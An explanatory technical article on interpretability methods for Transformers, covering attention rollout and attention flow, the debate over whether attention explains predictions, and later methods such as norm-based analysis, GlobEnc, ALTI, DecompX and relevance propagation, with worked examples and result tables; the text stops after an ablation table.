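# Attention rollout and attention flow: the criticisms and the methods that followed

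## How attention rollout and attention flow work, and the dispute over attention as explanation

Attention rollout and attention flow estimate how much of each input token (a word or piece of a word) reaches a given position in a later layer of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced both methods. They use only the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each token draws on the others when a layer updates it. This makes them easy to apply to almost any Transformer, but most of the criticism starts from this reliance on attention weights, since a Transformer layer has other components too.

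### Inside a Transformer layer

A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the update as a series of additions to a running sum. The update begins with attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. A head computes a query vector for the token it is updating and a key vector for each token it may draw on. It multiplies the query with each key, scales the results, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The weight that token j receives when the head updates token i is written aᵢⱼ.

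The head then multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a value vector vⱼ, and its output for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The layer sums the outputs of all its heads and adds the result to xᵢ, the vector that token i had before. This addition is called the residual connection, and it lets xᵢ pass through the layer unchanged alongside what attention adds.

The feed-forward network, or MLP, comes next. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix. Another residual connection then adds the result to the running sum. The network handles each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a stable range by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and rescaling. Early Transformers applied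 it after each block, while modern ones apply it before.

In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other token. A decoder such as GPT-2 has a causal mask, which restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. Encoders that classify text often have an extra input token, CLS, whose final vector is passed to the classifier.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Attention weights are positive, sum to 1 and look good as a heat map over a sentence. Researchers therefore began presenting them as attributions, which score how important each input token is to the model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this habit to early visualization studies, in which the patterns were intuitive and seemed to follow linguistic structure.

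Such a map can look right to people without showing how the model works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects how the model reached its decision. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. The worst case may be an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model.

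Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they compare attributions with other measures of importance. In leave-one-out, they remove or blank a token, run the model again, and record how much the output changes. Gradient-based importance measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's input vector. Neither is ground truth. If either of two tokens would suffice for a prediction, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, as *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) points out. Blanking a token can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and gradients can saturate, giving a small score to a token that matters a great deal.

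Jain and Wallace (2019) used these measures in *Attention is not Explanation* to examine models for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Most of the models had a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions, with one attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should rank words roughly as gradients and leave-one-out do. The rankings agreed only weakly. On IMDb film reviews, the mean Kendall correlation (1 for the same ranking, 0 for no relation) was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. In classifying posts as hockey or baseball, the correlation with gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple averaging encoder, which transforms each word on its own, the IMDb correlation rose to about 0.65.

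They also tested whether a model's attention weights were the only ones that would produce its output. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the model's own that left the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). They found such weights for a large share of texts, often close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction at 0.01. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, where changing the attention on positive cases did change the output, probably because a few words in those notes are enough to identify the disease.

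In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but criticized their search for alternative attention weights. They argued that attention weights can't be separated from the rest of the model, because the model computes them with parameters it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had instead invented new weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that offering attention as *an* explanation doesn't mean claiming it is the only one.

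They also ran experiments to support the argument. In the first, they retrained the models with the attention weights frozen to be uniform. F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, hardly changed on several datasets. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, a set of film-review sentences. The drop was larger for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that if a model does not need attention, showing that its attention weights can be altered proves little, and they dropped the two news datasets.

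Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original model's predictions while keeping their attention far from the original's. This worked on all four remaining datasets, so alternative distributions exist even under the stricter rule, though the per-text search had exaggerated how easy they are to find. To compare the alternatives with the originals, they fed both kinds of weights into a diagnostic model that processes each word without its context. On SST, its F1 was 0.824 with the originally trained weights, 0.592 with the adversarial ones and 0.812 with uniform weights, so training the weights added very little over leaving them uniform. Trained attention helped more on the diabetes data, where it scored 0.753, against 0.404 for uniform weights and 0.503 for adversarial ones. On the anemia dataset, the adversarial weights did as well as the trained ones.

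Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a refutation. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that Jain and Wallace rely on the premise that similar decisions should have similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the premise that models making the same predictions reason in the same way. Both premises are open to doubt. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the status of attention weights as contested, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting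 results.

### From one attention layer to many

Both 2019 papers drew their conclusions from recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM did badly because its vector for a word already carries information from the other words, yet the heat map assigns the score to the original word. In a Transformer, this mixing happens again at every layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that input tokens mix heavily and become harder to identify in later layers, although a trained decoder can still recover most of them.

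Abnar and Zuidema took up this problem of mixing. An attention weight in layer five is the share of attention given to the mixture now at a position, which need not be the word that started there. In *attention flow*, a blog post about the paper, Abnar (2020) gives the example of a model that reads "The key to the cabinets" and must predict whether the missing verb is singular or plural. "Key" reaches CLS in two steps. In layer 1 the verb's position attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3 CLS attends mostly to the verb's position. The attention map of any single layer does not show this connection. In the last layer, for example, CLS spreads its attention almost evenly over all positions, which would suggest that no word matters more than another.

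### Attention rollout

Rollout adds up all such routes. Let A be the matrix of attention weights in one layer, averaged over its heads, with one row for each token being updated. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's effect as V + AV, where V is the old vectors and AV is the attention update. This equals (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Each row of A + I sums to 2, so they halve the matrix to get 0.5A + 0.5I. The one half comes from this renormalization, not from measuring how much the residual connection carries. The resulting matrix also leaves out the value vectors.

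Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices, from the last layer down to the first. If each entry is the proportion of information that passes from one token to another within a layer, then the product of the entries along a path is the proportion that passes along the whole path. Matrix multiplication adds up these products over every path between an input token and a position in a later layer, which gives the total proportion that passes between them.

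Take two tokens and two layers, with A₁ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.2, 0.8]] and A₂ = [[0.4, 0.6], [0.5, 0.5]]. Averaging each with the identity gives [[0.75, 0.25], [0.1, 0.9]] and [[0.7, 0.3], [0.25, 0.75]]. For the first token after layer two, rollout assigns

- to input token 1: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.555
- to input token 2: 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.445

Raw attention in the last layer reverses this ranking, giving the tokens 0.4 and 0.6. The plain product A₂A₁, without the identity matrix, also reverses it, giving 0.32 and 0.68. In this small example, the ranking therefore depends on the assumption that the residual connection contributes half.

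### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph and matrices as rollout but treats each matrix entry as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the maximum flow between the later position and that token, which is the most that can be sent without exceeding any pipe's capacity and with as much leaving each intermediate point as enters it. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow takes the minimum of the entries along a path, whereas rollout multiplies them.

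In the example, the route from the first token back to input token 1 through the first token's middle position has capacities 0.7 and 0.75, so it carries 0.7. The route through the second token has capacities 0.3 and 0.1, so it carries 0.1, for a total of 0.80. For input token 2, the routes carry 0.25 and 0.3, for a total of 0.55. The two scores need not sum to 1, because each is computed separately and may use capacity that the other also used. With only two layers, the routes to a given input token never share a connection, so their flows can be added. In deeper networks the routes overlap, and finding the maximum takes a maximum-flow algorithm.

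For n tokens and d layers, Abnar and Zuidema give a computational complexity on the order of d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the bound for flow by sixteen, and Ferrando and colleagues report that people seldom use flow because of its complexity.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that attention flows, unlike raw attention, rollout or leave-one-out scores, are Shapley values, the standard solution in game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Their proof assumes that blocking one token doesn't change the flow through the others. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in which two tokens each have an edge of capacity 0.5 into the same node, and that node can pass on only 0.5. Once one token's flow uses that capacity, the other adds nothing. Metzger and colleagues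 restored the result by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of those flows, a correspondence they call trivial. In both versions the payoff is an amount of flow through the attention graph, so the Shapley guarantee does not extend to the model's predictions.

### The original evidence

For their main test Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder, with six layers and eight heads, on the verb-number task. It was right 96% of the time. They scored each input token by blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces the token with an "unknown" symbol and records the change in the probability of the correct class. They then computed the rank correlation (Spearman's) between these scores and the attention from CLS, over 2,000 test sentences. The averages by layer were:

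| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, where people usually look, both methods correlate much better with blank-out scores than raw attention does. But raw attention already reaches 0.69 in layer 1, before any mixing has taken place, so on this task rollout through six layers gains almost nothing over raw attention in the first. The correlations with gradients follow a similar pattern. Raw attention reaches 0.53 in layer 1 and 0.46 in layer 6, where rollout reaches 0.54 and flow 0.61. In layer 1, the two methods differ from raw attention only by adding the identity matrix, which lowers the blank-out correlation from 0.69 to 0.32.

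Results on a pretrained model were much weaker. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Across the 100 sentences tested, scores varied far more between sentences (standard deviations of about 0.2) than between methods. The methods rank in the expected order, but the ranking hardly matters because all three correlate so weakly with gradients.

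Abnar and Zuidema also examined how BERT fills in a hidden pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [hidden] book", BERT gave "his" a higher probability than "her", and both methods pointed to "author" more than to "Sara". In "Mary convinced John of [hidden] love", it gave "her" the higher probability, and only flow pointed to "Mary". Abnar suspects that rollout exaggerates differences because it multiplies weights, which can turn an error in the approximation into a confident wrong answer. These examples count as successes because they match what a reader expects the model to rely on. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that match is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness, which should be tested without human judgement.

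### The authors' caveats, and what critics attacked

Abnar and Zuidema wrote that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, and they offered their methods as diagnostic tools that make many simplifying assumptions. All their correlation tests used encoders without a causal mask, a caveat that has become more important as the field has moved to decoders. In a decoder, later tokens can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, so both methods will favor the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema advised normalizing for the number of positions each token can attend to. Metzger and colleagues later developed such a correction for flow, designed to give every position the same score when attention is equal everywhere.

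Later theory supports the warning about rollout. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a causal model made only of attention, the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token as layers are added, whatever the text. This happens because every token can draw on the first one, directly or through others, while the first can draw only on itself. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) reported that adding the identity matrix at a fixed weight of one half slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it. The paper also compared rollout with gradient-based influence in ten language models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. The average distance between the two profiles over positions (0 if identical) was 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the residual share measured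 in each layer. These are averages over many texts, computed with simplified attention matrices, so they are stronger evidence of a bias toward early positions than of an error in any one explanation.

Critics questioned several assumptions, including the fixed weight of one half given to the residual connection. Rollout and flow also treat the attention weight as the measure of a token's contribution, regardless of the value vector it multiplies. They leave out the feed-forward networks and layer normalization, and they usually average the heads in a layer as if they were interchangeable. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that attention-based methods, including rollout, reveal internal routing but do not measure a token's influence on the final prediction. In a classifier, rollout and flow therefore produce the same map for every class the model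 could have chosen.

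## What a token contributes to a layer: value vectors, residual connections and feed-forward networks

Rollout and flow use the attention weight aᵢⱼ to measure what token j contributes to token i. This would be right if all value vectors had the same length and nothing else in the layer changed the result. Since 2020, several research groups have tested this assumption by taking the layer's other components into account, and have built new measures from their findings.

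### Value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, began by rewriting the output of an attention head. After adding up the weighted value vectors, a head multiplies the sum by an output matrix W. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

yᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ)W = Σⱼ aᵢⱼf(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) = vⱼW.

The output is therefore a sum with one vector per token, and token j's part is aᵢⱼf(xⱼ). In norm-based analysis, Kobayashi and colleagues measure the token's contribution by the length of this vector, ‖aᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 4 contributes 0.8. When a layer has several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's vectors from all the heads before measuring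 the length, so contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. Rollout can't show this cancellation because it averages attention weights over heads.

They applied the analysis to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) was on average 22% of its mean. This variation is modest but systematic. Researchers already knew that BERT gives very large attention weights to SEP, the separator token placed after each passage. SEP's transformed vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation between weight and length of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. SEP contributes little because its short vectors largely cancel out its large weights.

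This supports an earlier guess that a head attends to SEP when no other token has useful information for it. It would also explain why changing the weights on SEP hardly affects BERT's predictions. Rollout treats those weights as a measure of contribution, so it overstates how much separators and punctuation contribute.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the norms against human word alignments. In a German-to-English translation model, they paired each English word with the German word that contributed most to it, as measured by attention weights or by norms. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norms. Agreement with human alignments is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness, but the improvement would be hard to explain if vector lengths were irrelevant.

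Current language models show a similar pattern at the first token of a text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) groups these first tokens with SEP and CLS as "attention sinks", which receive far more attention than their content justifies. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value vector at a sink is three to ten times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

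A short value vector can still matter. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that shrinking the value vector of the first token, the attention sink, toward zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-8B, a decoder, steadily raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The paper's explanation is that the sink's vector points against the vectors of meaningful tokens and so dampens them. Norm-based analysis misses this effect because it measures a vector's length but not its direction.

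### The residual connection

Norms also make it possible to compare attention with the residual connection, since both add vectors to the same sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to the whole attention block, which consists of attention, the residual connection and the layer normalization that follows. The residual connection adds one more vector, xᵢ. Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation computed from the whole sum. Once computed, that number is the same for every part, so one can subtract each part's own mean, divide by the shared standard deviation and rescale. The parts then add up exactly to the block's output, apart from a constant bias.

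They then sorted the parts into those that come from other tokens and those the token keeps of itself, through both the residual connection and attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio is the length of the summed vectors from other tokens, divided by that length plus the length of what the token keeps. A ratio of 0.5 means equal shares. The table gives the mean ratio, in percent, for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, as the calculation includes more of the block.

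| Measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Norms, attention alone | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half (rollout) | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Norms, attention and residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Norms, attention, residual and layer normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout's rule gives 48.6% rather than 50% because tokens also attend slightly to themselves. The measured ratio, 18.8%, is well under half of that. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to three causes. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices tend to shrink the vectors they transform, to an estimated 0.88 of their length. Much of the attention weight also goes to tokens with short vectors, such as SEP. The rescaling in layer normalization then reduces the ratio further, from 22.3% to 18.8%.

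In the two-token example, rollout gave the second token a share of 0.445. Suppose instead that both layers have BERT's mean ratio of 0.188. Each token has only one other token to draw on, so both matrices become [[0.812, 0.188], [0.188, 0.812]], and the second token's share falls to 0.812 × 0.188 + 0.188 × 0.812, or about 0.305. Rollout therefore mixes the tokens more thoroughly than BERT does, and the difference compounds with depth. Over twelve layers, the path that never leaves its starting position carries 0.812¹², or about 8% of the total, at the measured ratio, but only 0.514¹², or about 0.03%, at rollout's ratio.

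Using 0.188 everywhere instead of one half would also be inaccurate, because individual ratios in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. They were generally higher in early layers than in late ones, and in the middle and late layers they were higher for masked words, which BERT has to predict from context. The mean also varies by model, from 37% in the two-layer BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large. All 32 models in the study were encoders. However, in the comparison by Herasimchyk and colleagues, using a measured residual share brought rollout much closer to gradients, which suggests that the fixed half is a poor fit for decoders too.

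### The feed-forward network

The feed-forward network holds about two-thirds of a typical layer's parameters. It processes each token separately, but the vector it receives is already a mixture of several tokens. It can change how much one token contributes to another by strengthening some parts of that mixture and weakening others.

Suppose a vector inside the feed-forward network is (−3, 1), where token A supplied the −3 and token B the 1. Measured by vector length, A contributes three times as much as B. The network then applies its activation function, the nonlinear step between its two matrices. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving only B's contribution, (0, 1).

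The same nonlinearity prevents a simple split. ReLU turns 3 + (−2) into 1, but applied to the two parts separately it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, a preprint they revised in 2024, get around this with integrated gradients. This method raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and credits each input with its part of the resulting change. If g is the activation function, S the sum of the parts and sⱼ the part from token j, then token j receives

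sⱼ × ∫₀¹ g′(tS) dt = sⱼ × g(S)/S,

provided that g(0) = 0. In the example, S and g(S) are both 1, so the parts receive 3 and −2, which add up to the correct output of 1.

Other ways of dividing the output, such as Shapley values, also add up correctly, so this property alone doesn't make the division the right one. On BERT-tiny, Shapley values and integrated gradients gave similar results, but for an input of 15 tokens Shapley values took more than 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

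Kobayashi and colleagues compared maps of token contributions before and after the feed-forward network, measuring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. The change averaged 0.21 across layers in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The token pairs whose contributions the network increased most were often pieces of the same word, compound nouns or parts of a name. For the input "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by a hidden word, the network in BERT's last layer increased the contribution of "Tokyo" to the hidden position.

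Much of this effect disappears before the layer ends. In most layers, the vector that the second residual connection carries past the network is more than twice as long as the network's output. The network's effect also depends on a few entries with extreme values, which the next layer normalization tends to shrink. Ignoring the 1% of entries that this normalization shrinks most reduced the average change to 0.09 in BERT-base and 0.02 in GPT-2. Leaving out the feed-forward network therefore still matters, but less than its share of the parameters suggests, at least for measuring which tokens contribute to which.

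A method can also include the feed-forward network without splitting it. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduce Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in a given layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer. The token's score is the distance between the new output and the original. Zuidema had helped create rollout, but this paper describes rollout's equal weighting of attention and the residual connection as "unjustified".

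They tested several measures on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of a hidden word, as "museums" determines "these" in "Jeffrey has not passed these museums". Raw attention identified the decisive word less well than random scores, and norms did much better. Adding the residual connection and the first layer normalization to the norms made it look as if BERT hardly used the decisive word, while Value Zeroing highlighted it more than any other measure of mixing. A measure that covers more of the attention half of a layer, but still leaves out the feed-forward network, can therefore be more misleading than a simpler one.

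### From one layer to the whole model: GlobEnc and ALTI

These measures describe single layers, but explaining a prediction requires combining them across layers. Two methods from 2022 do this with rollout's matrix product, replacing the raw attention weights with better measures of each token's contribution.

In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) use norms that include attention, both residual connections and both layer normalizations. They leave out the feed-forward network because it can't be split linearly, although its output still affects the standard deviation in the second normalization. To test the method, they added the components step by step and compared each version with gradient×input, which multiplies a token's input vector by its gradient and takes the length of the result. The table gives the mean rank correlations for BERT models fine-tuned on sentiment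 in film reviews (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain). Every row uses rollout's matrix product.

| What enters the product | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, residual fixed at one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
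| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both layer normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On SST-2, replacing attention weights with norms raises the correlation by 0.72, and replacing the fixed half with the actual residual raises it by another 0.25. These results support both criticisms of rollout, and correcting either problem helps even when the other remains. The low score for standard rollout does not contradict the weakly positive score that Abnar and Zuidema reported, because they used DistilBERT and a different gradient measure.

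The drop to −0.21 fits Mohebbi and colleagues' result for single layers. Modarressi and colleagues point out that each layer normalization has a few extreme scaling weights, and that the extreme weights in the first are opposite to those in the second. They suspect that the two normalizations partly cancel each other out. If so, a method that stops after the first would measure distortions that the second removes. All these figures measure agreement with gradient×input, which only approximates what the model uses.

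Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the decomposition of the attention block but objected to measuring its parts by their length. Length ignores direction, although the parts of the sum point in many different directions. The usual Euclidean length also squares every entry, so a few extreme entries can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, asks instead how close each part comes to the complete output. If Tⱼ is token j's part and y is the output, the distance between them is dⱼ = ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁. This is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries. The contribution is

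cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dₖ).

For example, the parts (2, 2) and (1, −1) sum to the output (3, 1). Their Euclidean lengths are about 2.83 and 1.41, so measuring by norm gives them shares of 0.67 and 0.33. ALTI starts with the output's Manhattan length, which is 4, and subtracts each part's Manhattan distance to the output, which is 2 for the first part and 4 for the second. The results are 2 and 0, so the shares are 1 and 0.

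The zero is debatable because (1, −1) did change the result. Without it, the output would have been (2, 2). ALTI assigns zero to a part that opposes the output, so it can't represent the kind of suppression that *Contribution Weights* describes at attention sinks.

Measuring closeness worked much better than measuring length. Ferrando and colleagues compared the two by comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the highest-ranked tokens are deleted. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.134 with plain norms and 0.300 with closeness, using Euclidean distance in both cases. Switching to Manhattan distance raised the closeness score only slightly, to 0.317. The baseline was weak, because the plain norms included the first layer normalization but not the second, which was the worst combination in GlobEnc's ablation. But ALTI also scored higher than the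 full GlobEnc.

Adding the second layer normalization to ALTI made almost no difference, whereas GlobEnc depends on it. A likely reason is that extreme entries distort ALTI's measure less, leaving less for the second normalization to correct.

### DecompX: keeping the vectors

GlobEnc and ALTI both keep rollout's matrix product and do not decompose the feed-forward network. The product requires a single non-negative number for each pair of tokens in each layer, so the direction of every vector is lost before the layers are combined. If a token reaches a later position by two routes, as (1, 0) and as (−1, 0), its contributions cancel, but the matrix product adds two positive numbers and gives a positive contribution.

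Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by never reducing the vectors to numbers along the way. They represent each position as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and pass every one of these through the layer separately:

- Attention multiplies the vectors by the model's attention weights and matrices, then adds up those that trace back to the same input token.
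- The residual connections and layer normalizations act on each vector as in the earlier decompositions.
- In the feed-forward network, each vector is multiplied, entry by entry, by the ratio of the activation function's output to its input.

That ratio is g(S)/S, the factor that integrated gradients produce. With a starting point of zero, the formulas of DecompX and of Kobayashi and colleagues divide the activation in the same way, except that DecompX distributes the bias terms among the tokens and Kobayashi and colleagues keep them separate. Kobayashi and colleagues nevertheless describe DecompX's step as a coarse linear approximation and their own as free of approximation.

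After the last layer, DecompX sends the vectors at CLS through the classifier, which is a small feed-forward network. This gives each token a positive or negative score for every class, and the scores for a class add up to the model's score for it.

Modarressi and colleagues also tested which of these changes matter. They masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded the average drop in the predicted class's probability. On SST-2 the drop was 0.307 for GlobEnc, 0.326 for GlobEnc with the feed-forward network added, and 0.627 for DecompX, so including the network explains little of DecompX's advantage over GlobEnc. Even without the network and the bias terms, carrying the vectors through the layers did better than GlobEnc's matrix product. Within DecompX, removing the classifier worsened the results more than removing either the network or the biases. They tested only BERT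 and RoBERTa on English text classification because they lacked the computing resources for larger models such as GPT-2.

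## Which tokens count for which class: relevance propagation

Unlike DecompX, rollout produces the same map for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf had already criticized this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). They also objected that rollout does not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel out add up instead.

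Suppose a classifier of film reviews has one layer with one head and, for simplicity, no residual connection. CLS gives "brilliant" and "dull" an attention weight of 0.5 each. Their value vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 2), so the head's output is (2, 1). The positive class's score is the first entry minus the second, which is 1, and the negative class's score is the second minus the first, which is −1. "Brilliant" adds 2 to the positive score and "dull" subtracts 1 from it. For the negative score, these signs are reversed.

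Rollout gives "brilliant" and "dull" equal scores for both classes. Norm-based analysis gives "brilliant" twice the score of "dull", and these scores are also the same for both classes. GlobEnc and ALTI scores don't depend on the class either, as Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà concede for ALTI.

One reply is that rollout describes how information flows through a network, and flow does not depend on a class. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also describes rollout as an intuitive way to track information flow. The reply holds for questions such as whether "key" reaches the verb's position by a certain layer, or how quickly tokens mix, but it fails when someone uses the map to explain a classification, because a map that is identical for "positive" and "negative" can't show why the model chose one of them. Abnar and Zuidema's main test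 partly used rollout this way, since they compared it with changes in the probability of the correct class.

### From a class score back to the tokens

Chefer and colleagues built on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015 that passes a class score backward through a network. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, ideally without changing the total. In a linear layer, an input's share is its contribution to the output divided by the sum of all contributions. Their method works as follows:

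1. Start with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the class in question and a 0 for every other class.
2. Pass this relevance back through every layer. In layers with learned weights, count only positive contributions.
3. Rescale the relevance at residual connections and at matrix products such as attention weights times value vectors.
4. In each layer, multiply the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if that weight increased slightly.
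5. Set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
6. Add the identity matrix, multiply the matrices of all layers together, and read off the row for CLS.

The rescaling in step 3 solves two problems. At a matrix product, the usual rule assigns all the relevance to the attention weights and all of it again to the value vectors, so the total doubles. At a residual connection, the total stays the same, but the two shares can become very large. If the old vector has an entry of 1000 and attention adds −999, the result is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues instead divide the total in proportion to the absolute values of the shares, which gives each side about 0.5.

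This keeps the numbers stable but hides that the two sides opposed each other. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which applies LRP to every elementary operation in a network, also splits relevance at additions according to absolute size.

In the film-review example, the positive score is 2 − 1. Counting only positive contributions sends all the relevance to the first entry of the head's output, and from there to "brilliant". After rescaling, the attention weight on "brilliant" has a relevance of 0.5 and the one on "dull" has 0. Multiplying these by their gradients, 4 and −2, gives 2 and 0. The same steps give 0 and 1 for the negative class, so the map now changes with the class.

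The table compares the method with rollout.

| | Attention rollout | Relevance times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for a pair of tokens | Attention weight | Relevance of the attention weight × its gradient |
| Changes with the class | No | Yes |
| Negative values | None arise | Set to zero |
| Heads | Plain average | Average of the products, so heads with little effect on the class count for little |
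| Residual connection | Identity matrix | Identity matrix |
| Combining layers | Matrix product | Matrix product |

The last two rows are the same, so the new method still does not measure the residual share. The identity matrix always contributes 1, but the size of the other entries depends on the gradients. Doubling every class score would double the gradients and so shift the balance between attention and the residual connection, even though the model would still choose the same class.

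### What the negative values would have shown

The map for the positive class gives "dull" a 0, the same as a word that had no effect, although "dull" lowered the score by 1. The map therefore doesn't show why the model rated a review only weakly positive. A practical reason to drop negative values is that two negative entries along a path would multiply to a positive one. But this problem comes from multiplying matrices across layers, and DecompX avoids it by keeping the vectors.

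Setting negative products to zero doesn't remove all the opposing evidence either. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that multiplying relevance by the gradient gives roughly the square of the relevance. If an attention weight has both negative relevance and a negative gradient, the product is positive and stays in the map.

### Where the improvement comes from

Chefer and colleagues tested variants of their method on a vision Transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. They masked the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured the area under the model's resulting accuracy curve, where lower is better.

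| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 |
| Only the block nearest the output | 18.01 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 18.23 |
| Only a block near the input | 27.33 |

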